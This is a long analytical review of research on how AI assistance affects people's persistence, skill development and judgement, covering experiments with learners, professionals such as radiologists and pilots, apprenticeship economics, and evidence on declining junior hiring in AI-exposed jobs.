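People can lose motivation much faster than they could lose any skill, according to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each answer in advance, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The other participants did all the problems without AI.

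| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In each experiment, the people who had used AI solved fewer of the last problems. Extra skipping could account for about half of the gap, or less if the people who skipped would have got the problem wrong anyway. In the first experiment, for example, the AI group's solve rate was 17 points lower, its skip rate was 9 points higher and its rate of wrong answers was 8 points higher.

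The first experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which probably left more weak performers in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before the AI was available. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

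How well people did seemed to depend on how they used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The two groups of AI users had done about equally well on the first test, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the result.

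Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who rely on AI don't find out what they can do by themselves. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. Some of the gap may also come from a missed warm-up, because the people without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems and those who copied answers had not.

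The participants weren't professionals, and their pay did not depend on getting the answers right. A radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis has a stronger reason to persist. The participants were also tested immediately after losing the AI, so the effect might have worn off within an hour. The experiments supplement the colonoscopy studies with evidence from random assignment that people can do worse without AI almost at once, too soon for them to have forgotten how to do fractions.

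### Can people do the task but miss the machine's mistakes?

The colonoscopy results, the navigation test and the fraction problems all measure unaided performance. Output judgement, the ability to tell whether the AI is right, is a different skill, and news reports about deskilling seldom separate the two. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 had the correct answers, so participants had essentially no AI errors to catch.

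The two can differ greatly. Suppose, for example, that a group of patients has 100 polyps in total and the software marks 90 of them. A doctor working alone finds 70. With the software on, she notices all 90 marked polyps and finds 70% of the other 10, so she misses three.

| | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 | 3 |
| Her searching skill falls to 60% | 40 | 4 |
| Her skill is unchanged, but with the software on she finds only 30% of unmarked polyps | 30 | 7 |

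In the second row, she misses ten more polyps on a test without AI but only one more in her usual work with it. In the third, she misses more than twice as many polyps with the software on as she did at first, but a test without AI would show no problem. The example assumes that the polyps the software misses are no harder for her to find than the rest. If they are harder, she would miss more of them in every row.

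The third row resembles what happened to the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study when the AI missed a cancer. Both that study and the mammogram experiment with planted wrong suggestions measured whether people notice an AI's mistakes. But neither tested the same readers before and after a long period of using AI, so they can't show whether readers had become worse at noticing those mistakes.

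Doctors could get better at judging false alarms while getting worse at searching without the software. Each mark the software makes gives them practice at deciding whether it shows a real polyp, which may be how the mid-career doctors in Barkun and colleagues' interviews learnt to ignore some alerts.

Casner and colleagues came closest to testing whether experienced people can still catch a machine's mistakes after years of automation. Without telling the pilots, they switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. When the pilot's altimeter began to give wrong readings, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters in the cockpit. Twelve followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

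A fault in the airspeed system was harder, because it made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 still flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off four or more times. Pilots whose minds had wandered more during the session tended to set it off more often. Those who said they practised handling puzzling readings in their regular training did no better on any of the faults.

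Noticing that a machine is wrong is therefore only part of the skill, since a person must also work out what is true and act on it. But like the navigation test, this test had no earlier scores or comparison group, so we can't tell whether automation had weakened the pilots' ability to deal with faults or they had never been good at it. A broken altimeter is also unlike an AI system that gives a plausible wrong diagnosis.

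Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection with the software on improved over the three years, which offers some indirect reassurance. But this measures the doctors and the software together, so it doesn't show whether the doctors became better or worse at finding the polyps that the software missed.

None of these studies measured the same experts' ability to catch AI errors before and after months of using AI. A researcher could give doctors videos in which the software misses some polyps and marks some harmless folds, test them again with new videos after a year of using AI, and compare their results with those of doctors who worked without it. For now, the main reason to expect a decline in this ability is indirect. If experts catch AI errors mostly because they have a good answer of their own, anything that makes their own answers worse should also make those errors harder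 to catch.

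## Do beginners who learn with AI develop judgement?

An experienced radiologist can often catch her software's errors because she has already worked out a better answer. A trainee can't do that yet, and if the software reads the films for her, she may never learn to. Beginners are easier to study than experts in one respect, because researchers can randomly assign some of them to learn with AI and then test everyone without it. Results range from clear harm to clear benefit, and seem to depend largely on how much of the thinking the learner still does.

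### Never-skilling and mis-skilling

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review for doctors who teach trainees, lists two dangers besides deskilling. Never-skilling is failing to develop an essential skill. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors as if they were correct. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the three terms together, and notes that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career.

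Failing to learn a skill and learning it wrongly damage judgement in different ways. In the earlier example of 100 films, the radiologist scored 80 alone, the software scored 85, and perfect choices between their readings would have scored 95. A trainee who never learns to read films has nothing to compare with the software's answers, so she accepts them all and scores 85. A mis-skilled trainee who has learnt to read every film exactly as the software does also scores 85, and she would beat the radiologist on a test without AI. But she makes the same 15 errors as the software. Because her readings never differ from the software's, she never has a reason to look again, and even perfect choices between them could not raise the score above 85.

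Researchers quoted by JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals, propose that never-skilling happens in three ways. Learners may fail to develop clinical reasoning, fail to learn when to trust an AI's output and when to check it, or stop monitoring their own thinking. The second is a failure of output judgement, but most trials measure something closer to the first. However, Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a chatbot's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. The study shows that the students had poor output judgement, but not that learning with AI caused it.

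### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a skill that people need to catch an AI's errors. They recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, which none of them had used before. Trio is an add-on for the programming language Python that lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a file. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, with written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write both programs correctly if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

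The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points, so one of the averages may be slightly off. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between about 4 and 27 percentage points. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

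The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. This is the most important result for judgement, because programmers have to do the same when they review an AI's code. A programmer who doesn't notice an error won't know to ask the assistant about it, as they could with a forgotten command.

Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without the assistant did better because they had made more mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors and had to fix them alone, while the typical programmer with the assistant ran into one. Some of these errors taught people how Trio works. For example, Python gives a warning when a program starts one of Trio's waiting operations but never waits for it to finish, and people who pasted in correct code seldom saw that warning. Because the assistant was accurate, its users also had few of its mistakes to learn from.

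The researchers had not planned to compare kinds of question, so the comparison needs repeating. The quiz tested a skill that people need to check AI code, but it didn't ask anyone to accept or reject an AI's answer, so it didn't directly measure how well they check it.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the people with the assistant into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
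|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the second program | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to check and fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

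The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without the assistant. The 12 in the last three averaged 33%. The lowest scorers kept having the assistant check the code, which might have looked careful to a manager but gave them little practice at checking it themselves.

We can't conclude that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose how to use the assistant. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, random assignment shows that access to AI lowered the average score, but not that one way of using it caused better scores than another. People who asked about concepts may have already understood this kind of programming better. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has a similar problem. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute by themselves, compared with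 3.86 for people who hadn't, but slower solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

The trial also lasted only about an hour, whereas skills take months or years to develop, and the programmers took the quiz immediately after the task. They didn't need Trio for their jobs, so they had less reason to learn it. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, which makes them beginners at Trio but not at programming. Someone new to both might lose more from using AI, because she wouldn't know which concepts to ask about. Shen and Tamkin expect bigger losses with AI agents that write code with less human involvement, but they did not test any.

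### A chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints

Schoolchildren are closer to being true beginners. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutor version of the same model, or without AI. The tutor had instructions meant to protect learning. It gave hints instead of solutions, and teachers helped to write the hints, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

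| | Practice, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with hints | 127% higher | No clear difference |

These are relative differences. If students without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, a 17% fall would leave the chatbot group with about 50.

A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought both tools were a great success. The students also overestimated how much they had learnt. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, told Scientific American that people in this position are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

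The plain chatbot solved the problems correctly only about half the time, and its method was often wrong, according to The Hechinger Report. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that students using it copied wrong answers, while students with the tutor tried the problems themselves. Students who copied could have learnt the chatbot's wrong method (mis-skilling) or no method at all (never-skilling). An exam score alone can't separate the two, because students lose marks either way. Researchers would have to check whether students repeated the chatbot's particular mistakes in the exam.

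The tutor prevented most of the harm, and its result is often described as a success. But while its users did 127% better in practice than students who practised without AI, they did no better in the exam. It's also unclear which feature helped. The tutor withheld answers, but it also had teachers' hints to draw on, so it may simply have given better help.

The same pattern seems to appear outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper covered by FutureEd, uses data from an online learning platform. Fan (2026) summarises its findings from 3.2 million interactions in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could do for them. They remembered less in supervised tests, while their unsupervised results rose. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and students may have changed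 in other ways over the same years.

### Trials in which AI helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports the opposite result. In supervised sessions, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. They then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the first test, a small to medium gain, and still had that advantage after a week. Their essays were hardly better while they had AI, but those they wrote without it a week later were better in style and relevance.

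Fan reports that the trial had 211 participants and that the gains were concentrated among those who had the AI explain concepts. Those who had it write text lost their gains when they no longer had the AI. This matches the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, although in both studies people chose how to use the tool.

A week is still a short delay. Fan also cites a 2025 trial by Barcaui, in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. The two trials show why an immediate quiz isn't enough to judge whether AI helps people learn, but they don't show that early gains turn into losses, because they differ in much more than the delay.

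AI can also help people learn a manual skill. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026), 24 surgical trainees each used a surgical robot to stitch wounds in pig kidneys ten times over a week. Half the trainees saw a red line on the screen that predicted where an expert would move the instrument next, except on the first, fifth and tenth attempts, when nobody saw it.

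The two groups started at a similar level. By the tenth attempt, trainees who had practised with the line did better on six of eight measures, even though it was now switched off. They closed the wound in 310 seconds on average, compared with 383, and their largest remaining gap was 3.5 millimetres, compared with 5.3. Their technique scores were 79% of the experts' level, compared with 67% for the other group. The number of failed stitching attempts did not clearly differ.

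Zhou and colleagues contrast this with the fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy clinics, but the Polish doctors already had their skill, while these trainees were still learning theirs. The researchers last tested the trainees only two days after their last guided practice, and never tested them on real patients. They also never showed trainees a bad line to see whether anyone would refuse to follow it. The trial is good evidence that AI can help a beginner learn to stitch, but it didn't test whether beginners learn to judge the AI.

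A study of trainee radiologists gives only limited evidence that they learnt from using AI. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trainees used an AI tool to score lung disease on chest X-rays. With the tool, they made fewer scoring errors, agreed with one another 22% more, and stayed alert to its mistakes. Oettl and colleagues take this as evidence that AI can improve trainees' skills. But better scores with the tool don't show that, because the Turkish students also scored better in practice while using AI. The trainees' alertness to the tool's mistakes is more encouraging, but to show that they had learnt anything, the researchers would need to test them without the tool and compare them with trainees who never had it.

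### What the better results have in common

In most of the successful cases, learners had to produce something of their own. The surgical trainees could see where the needle should go but had to move it themselves, and the students with the maths tutor had to work out the answer from a hint. Fan summarises a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, in which participants practised expressing empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large gain.

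Fan connects this with research on learning, which has found that practice that feels harder often produces longer-lasting knowledge. Another reason it should help with judging AI is that a trainee radiologist who writes down her own reading before she sees the software's will know, if the two disagree, that one of them is wrong. If she sees the software's reading first, she may never find out that she would have disagreed.

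She then needs to learn who was right. A semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues suggests that effort without feedback can be wasted. Fan reports that the odds of students revising their work were about three times as high after direct feedback as after prompts that only asked them to reflect. Beginners often don't know what to do when they are asked to reconsider their work.

The source of the feedback also matters. The surgical trainees could see the gap in the wound, whatever the red line had shown. A trainee radiologist who treats the software's reading as the correct answer has no such check and will learn its errors too. She needs biopsy results, or at least a teacher who has read the image independently.

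The third ingredient is testing without AI. These tests let learners and teachers see whether anyone has learnt anything, which they couldn't see from the Turkish students' practice marks. It's plausible that the tests also make people learn more, but none of these trials shows it. In the suturing trial, for example, both groups took the same unaided tests, so the tests can't explain why one group did better.

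Learners don't always need all three ingredients, either. The undergraduates who wrote essays had ordinary AI tools that would have done the writing for them, and on average they still learnt more. Fan cautions that although researchers have randomly assigned people to different tools, none of the trials she reviews randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did. The best available explanation is therefore that the learner's own thinking makes the difference, but this has not been established.

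### Could beginners learn to supervise instead?

All this assumes that beginners should learn to do the task themselves. If AI will do it from now on, perhaps they should learn to supervise the AI instead. Oettl and colleagues expect doctors' work to move towards managing and validating AI systems. They compare AI to the calculator, which they say freed mathematicians to work on harder problems.

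The comparison with calculators fits some skills. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because an assistant or a web search can easily correct slips in a command. But it fits other skills poorly, because a working calculator doesn't produce plausible wrong sums for its user to catch. Oettl and colleagues also say that supervising medical AI takes deep medical knowledge, and they consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling. So they can't mean that trainees should skip the practice that produces this knowledge, unless trainees can get it some other way.

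In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who had the assistant were worst at the skill a supervisor needs, which seems to count against the supervision plan. But the trial didn't teach them to supervise. The researchers told them to finish as fast as possible, and the assistant's code was mostly correct, so they had few errors to find. The two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code scored highest. Two people are too few to prove anything, but a course in supervision might teach something close to what they did.

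A fair test would divide beginners at random into three groups with equal training time. The first group would do the task by hand. The second would review AI output that contained known errors, decide whether to accept each piece, and then find out whether each decision was right. The third would split its time between the two kinds of training. Some months later, all three groups would judge new AI output, and the researchers would count the errors each group caught and the correct answers it wrongly rejected.

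The new output should include kinds of error that nobody met in training. If the people who only reviewed catch these as well as the people who did the work by hand, beginners can safely skip practising that task by hand. If they catch only the familiar kinds, they have learnt one tool's faults and will have to learn again when the developer replaces that tool.

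## Where will experienced people come from if AI does entry-level work?

Beginners need someone to employ them while they learn. In many professions, their routine work covers the cost of employing them. A junior lawyer reviews contracts and a junior banker builds spreadsheets, and both accept less pay than their work is worth because they are learning from senior colleagues. If AI takes over this work, firms have less reason to hire juniors. Years later, they may have too few experienced people to judge what the AI produces.

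### How routine work pays for training

Novices have long done routine work in exchange for training. Beane's *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* describes an apprentice in ancient Athens who spends his days hauling marble for a master sculptor and cleaning up after everyone. Today, a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, according to economist Luis Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The AI Becker problem*. That income covers the associate's salary and gives the firm a return on her training before she can leave.

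Firms need that early return because rivals can hire away the people they train, a problem that another economist, Gary Becker, identified. A lawyer who learns to draft contracts, for example, becomes more valuable to every law firm. Suppose training her costs her firm $200,000 and makes her worth $500,000 more to any firm. If she stayed for an extra $200,000 in pay, her firm would gain $100,000. But a rival that spent nothing on training could offer her an extra $400,000 and still gain $100,000. Her firm would then lose $100,000 by matching the offer or $200,000 by letting her go. Each firm would therefore rather hire trained lawyers than train them, although all of them would gain if they all trained lawyers and none poached.

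The lawyer herself gains most from the training, but she usually can't afford it, so the solution is for her to work in exchange for it.

### When does AI break the bargain?

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, worked out the most profitable way for an expert to run such an apprenticeship. In their model, the novice has no cash and can leave whenever he likes, taking what he has learnt with him. The expert teaches him gradually, because a novice who already knows everything has no reason to stay.

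A simplified version shows how much she can earn. Let a fully trained person produce 1 unit a year, and let *r* be the rate at which both people discount future income. The expert begins by teaching the novice enough, for free, to produce *k* a year. She then keeps all he produces until his training ends. He will put up with this only if finishing is worth at least as much to him as leaving now, which means that his productivity must grow at a rate of at least *r*. If it grew more slowly, the end of his training would be too far off to be worth waiting for. The expert earns most by making the training last as long as he will accept, so she teaches him at exactly that rate. Getting from *k* to 1 then takes ln(1/*k*)/*r* years. The growth exactly cancels the discounting, so each of those years is worth *k* to the expert today, and the whole apprenticeship is worth

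*k* × ln(1/*k*) / *r*

This is largest when *k* is 1/*e*, or about 0.37, where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Garicano and Rayo call this the 1/*e* rule. At a discount rate of 10%, the apprenticeship lasts ten years and is worth 3.7 years of a trained person's output to the expert.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to the model. It can now do the simplest work almost for free, so a novice has nothing to offer until he can outperform it. Rayo told Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing." But AI can also make a trained person more productive, which gives the novice more to learn and more to contribute once he is good. Let *a* be what AI produces alone and *b* what a fully trained person produces with its help. Their central result is that training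 is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if

*b* / *a* > *e*

If a trained person with AI produces less than about 2.7 times as much as AI alone, the expert has less knowledge left to sell, and training becomes shorter and may stop being worth offering.

The simplified version gives a sense of the sizes involved. When the ratio is below *e*, a novice with AI can produce *a* without training, so the apprenticeship lasts only ln(*b*/*a*)/*r* years and is worth *a* × ln(*b*/*a*)/*r*. The table again uses a 10% discount rate.

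| AI alone (*a*) | Trained person (*b*) | Ratio | Years of training | Worth to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | – | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3.3 | 10 | 11.0 |

If hiring and teaching a junior costs the equivalent of two years' output, the firm still makes a profit when AI alone produces 0.6, but not when it produces 0.9. In the last row, AI alone also produces 0.9, but it triples what a trained person can do, so apprentices are more valuable than in any other row. A firm that hires a junior today would have to guess how much AI will produce alone, and how much it will multiply a trained person's output, for years ahead.

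The model leaves out the many cases it takes to develop judgement based on experience. It assumes that the expert could pass on her knowledge quickly and spreads it over ten years only because she profits from doing so, which means a shorter apprenticeship does the novice no harm. But a radiologist who trains for one year instead of ten will have seen far fewer unusual lungs, however willing her teachers are. In work like hers, routine cases pay for the training and also provide much of it.

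### Can juniors keep their jobs and still learn less?

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows how skill could decline even if no junior lost a job. In the model, people are novices for one period of life and experts for the next. Novices start out identical and without savings. Each works for one expert, does routine tasks that machines can't do, and ends up as skilled as that expert. The best experts each teach several novices, so good methods spread and the economy grows.

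Imagine 100 experts and 100 novices. If every working expert needs four novices, the best 25 experts employ all the novices and the other 75 teach nobody. A machine then takes over half the routine tasks, so each expert needs only two novices and the best 50 experts can work. Output rises at once, because more experts are producing and the machine is better than novices at its tasks. All 100 novices still have jobs, but half of them now learn from less skilled experts, those ranked 26th to 50th, and will later pass on what they learnt.

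Let *m* be the number of novices each project needs and *s* the number of projects one top expert can run. Automation speeds up the spread of the best methods only if it raises

*s* × *m*

which is the number of novices who learn from each top expert. In the example *m* falls from 4 to 2, so each expert would have to run more than twice as many projects to make up for it. The effect on growth can be large when a few experts are far better than the rest. If skill follows a Pareto distribution (a standard way of describing such a spread) with a tail exponent of 3, skill grows by a factor of (*sm*)^(1/3) each generation. That is 59% with four novices per expert and 26% with two.

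In Ide's model, novices would like to pay for a place with a better teacher, but they have no savings, their wages can't go below zero, and they can't borrow because a lender couldn't repossess their knowledge if they defaulted. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. The best experts therefore ignore part of what a training place is worth to the novice, and the resulting loss can outweigh automation's immediate gain in output.

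Ide thinks the early evidence fits this better than the hopeful case in which experts take on many more projects. He admits that direct evidence is scarce, with only anecdotes so far of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

Young people may also turn away from these careers by choice. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model a career in which everyone must do junior tasks before senior ones. If a machine does a unit of junior work at cost *χ*, firms won't pay a person more than that. Let *α* be the weight of senior work in production. Without automation, junior pay is 1 − *α* and senior pay is *α*. Firms automate once *χ* is below 1 − *α*, and senior pay becomes

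*α* × ((1 − *α*)/*χ*)^((1 − *α*)/*α*)

With *α* at 0.6 and *χ* at 0.3, junior pay falls from 0.40 to 0.30 while senior pay rises from 0.60 to 0.73. For someone who counts later income at half its value, the career's worth drops from 0.70 to 0.66, and they may prefer a job that needs no experience. In this model, automation that is barely worth adopting lowers long-run output by driving people away from the career, while much better automation raises it. Asriyan and colleagues found that American industries more exposed to the automation of junior tasks later lost more jobs. Their data covered robots and software, though, so the finding supports the mechanism but is limited evidence about generative AI.

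### What happened to trainee surgeons

Beane's field study of robotic surgery, *Shadow Learning* (2019), describes trainees who kept their jobs but lost much of the practice. In traditional open surgery, a surgeon needs extra hands, so a trainee helps and takes over more of the operation as she improves. A surgical robot lets the surgeon do nearly everything alone from a console. Trainees spent much of their time watching, and only a minority became competent.

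Those who did learn used methods that hospitals discouraged or forbade. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They practised on simulators and studied recordings of operations. They took on operations near the limit of their ability with little of the close supervision that the rules required.

Beane observed and interviewed surgeons but did not assign anyone to a method, so the successful trainees may have been more determined than the rest. The robot was also not an AI system, because the surgeon controlled its movements. Still, a count of jobs in those hospitals would not have revealed the problem, so training can decline without showing up in employment figures.

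### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could do or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

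The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Young people already in those jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. Employment of young people fell mainly in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found something similar inside firms. They used American résumés and job advertisements to identify firms that were recruiting people to introduce generative AI. Junior employment at these firms fell, mainly because they hired more slowly. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, notes that the firms also promoted more of their existing juniors. If so, they could appear to have enough senior staff for several years while fewer juniors joined.

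Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that none of this proves AI is responsible. They find that young people's employment did about 18 percentage points worse in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. They can't tell whether that correction removes a distortion or part of AI's effect, because AI may be best at replacing the knowledge that degrees provide. Between 2022 and 2024, the same comparison gives a difference of 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in a national survey, and the survey difference could be due to chance.

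Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work for much of the decline. Supervising and teaching a beginner is harder when everyone works from home, and the jobs that can be done from home are largely the ones exposed to AI. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated the two effects separately, much greater exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated them together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect mostly disappeared.

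Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on their payroll data and got a different result. AI exposure still predicted a fall in juniors' share of new hires after they accounted for remote work. Exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, showed the same pattern among young workers. They attribute the disagreement to the data, which for Lambert and Schindler were online profiles and advertisements. The two teams also define juniors differently, with Brynjolfsson and colleagues using age and Lambert and Schindler using position and work history.

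Neither team has settled whether AI or remote work is the cause. The payroll gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, well after the move to remote work. This is some evidence that AI is the cause, but remote work could also have a delayed effect, as firms discover that beginners they rarely meet aren't learning. Lambert and Schindler also say that their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on jobs, because the results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

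Fewer juniors now means fewer experienced people later, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is remote work, a firm can bring beginners back to the office or learn to teach them remotely. Neither would help much if AI had left them nothing profitable to do.

Wu (2026) finds no spike in graduate unemployment. This is compatible with the payroll results, because young people who can't get a job exposed to AI may take a different one. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only about 2%. But a graduate who takes other work isn't on the way to becoming a senior analyst.

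### How long would a shortage take to appear?

Suppose a profession takes in 100 people a year, and each works for 30 years and counts as experienced after 10, so it has 1,000 juniors and 2,000 experienced people. Firms then halve their intake for five years before returning to normal.

| Years since the cut began | Juniors | Experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 750 | 2,000 |
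| 10 | 750 | 2,000 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The number of experienced people doesn't change for ten years. It then falls by 50 a year and is 12.5% lower by year 15. By then the firms have been hiring normally for a decade, and the junior ranks are full again. The shortage lasts until year 30, when the small cohorts begin to retire. Firms that noticed it in year 15 and doubled their intake wouldn't have any extra experienced people until year 25.

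A smaller but permanent cut takes even longer to show. If intake stayed 19% lower, the experienced group would be about 5% smaller after 15 years and 19% smaller after 30. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the 19% in the payroll study is a gap in employment relative to other occupations.

The example also assumes that training always takes ten years. If AI-assisted training cut this to seven and a half, 250 more people would count as experienced in year 15, exactly enough to fill the gap. Firms may also need fewer experienced people if AI lets each of them handle more work. But a firm can't know whether either will happen when it decides how many juniors to hire, and its staffing figures won't show any shortage for a decade.

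### Is entry-level work moving up?

A more hopeful view is that juniors will skip the drudgery and start with harder work. Rayo describes this to Kellogg Insight as one possible future, in which trained people's productivity keeps rising and apprentices have ever more to learn. Employers also seem fairly optimistic: in a March 2026 survey of roughly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, cited by McKinsey Quarterly, those who expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year outnumbered those who expected a decrease by nearly three to one. However, a third of employers said that AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn, so firms could hire more juniors but teach them less.

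AI may make beginners more attractive to employers, since the least experienced workers gained most from AI assistance in several studies Garicano lists, including one of 5,179 customer support agents. But the tools in those studies helped people who were still doing the job. In the models Garicano discusses, AI that can work by itself tends at first to replace people who do routine work and to benefit the experts above them. Better results with AI also don't show that a beginner is learning, as with the Turkish students' practice marks.

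The harder problem is getting juniors skilled enough to start the new work. Garicano's essay describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill a person needs to direct AI and notice its mistakes. Someone below it competes with the AI and can't yet supervise it. A junior lawyer who starts by checking AI-drafted contracts needs to recognise when an unusual business structure calls for different wording. Her predecessors learnt to do that by drafting ordinary contracts for years. Garicano and Rayo both want universities to do more of this training. That would move the cost from firms to students and taxpayers, and it would work only if a course can replace the years of drafting.

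Current data can't show whether entry-level work is becoming more valuable. Lambert and Schindler found that the share of job advertisements asking for three years' experience or less has fallen, but this could mean that firms now want more from beginners or no longer want them. If juniors were doing more valuable work, their starting pay might rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no clear link between AI exposure and young recruits' starting pay, although their data cover only base salaries, which may be slow to change.

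A proper test would follow people who entered the same occupation before and after their firms adopted AI. Researchers would need time sheets to see which tasks the juniors did, and staff records to see who supervised them and how soon they were promoted. After five years in the job, both groups would work through the same hard cases, first without AI and then with AI output that contained known errors. If the later group did at least as well and firms were hiring as many juniors as before, entry-level work would have shifted to more advanced tasks. If the later group were promoted just as quickly but caught fewer errors, firms would have senior staff with poorer judgement than their predecessors.

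## Can the judgement be taught directly or built into the tool?

If routine work no longer gives juniors years of practice, employers might try to teach them judgement directly, or design software that requires less of it. The cheapest option is a short course, which could warn people about an AI system's mistakes before they encounter them.

### Does a course on AI protect people from its errors?

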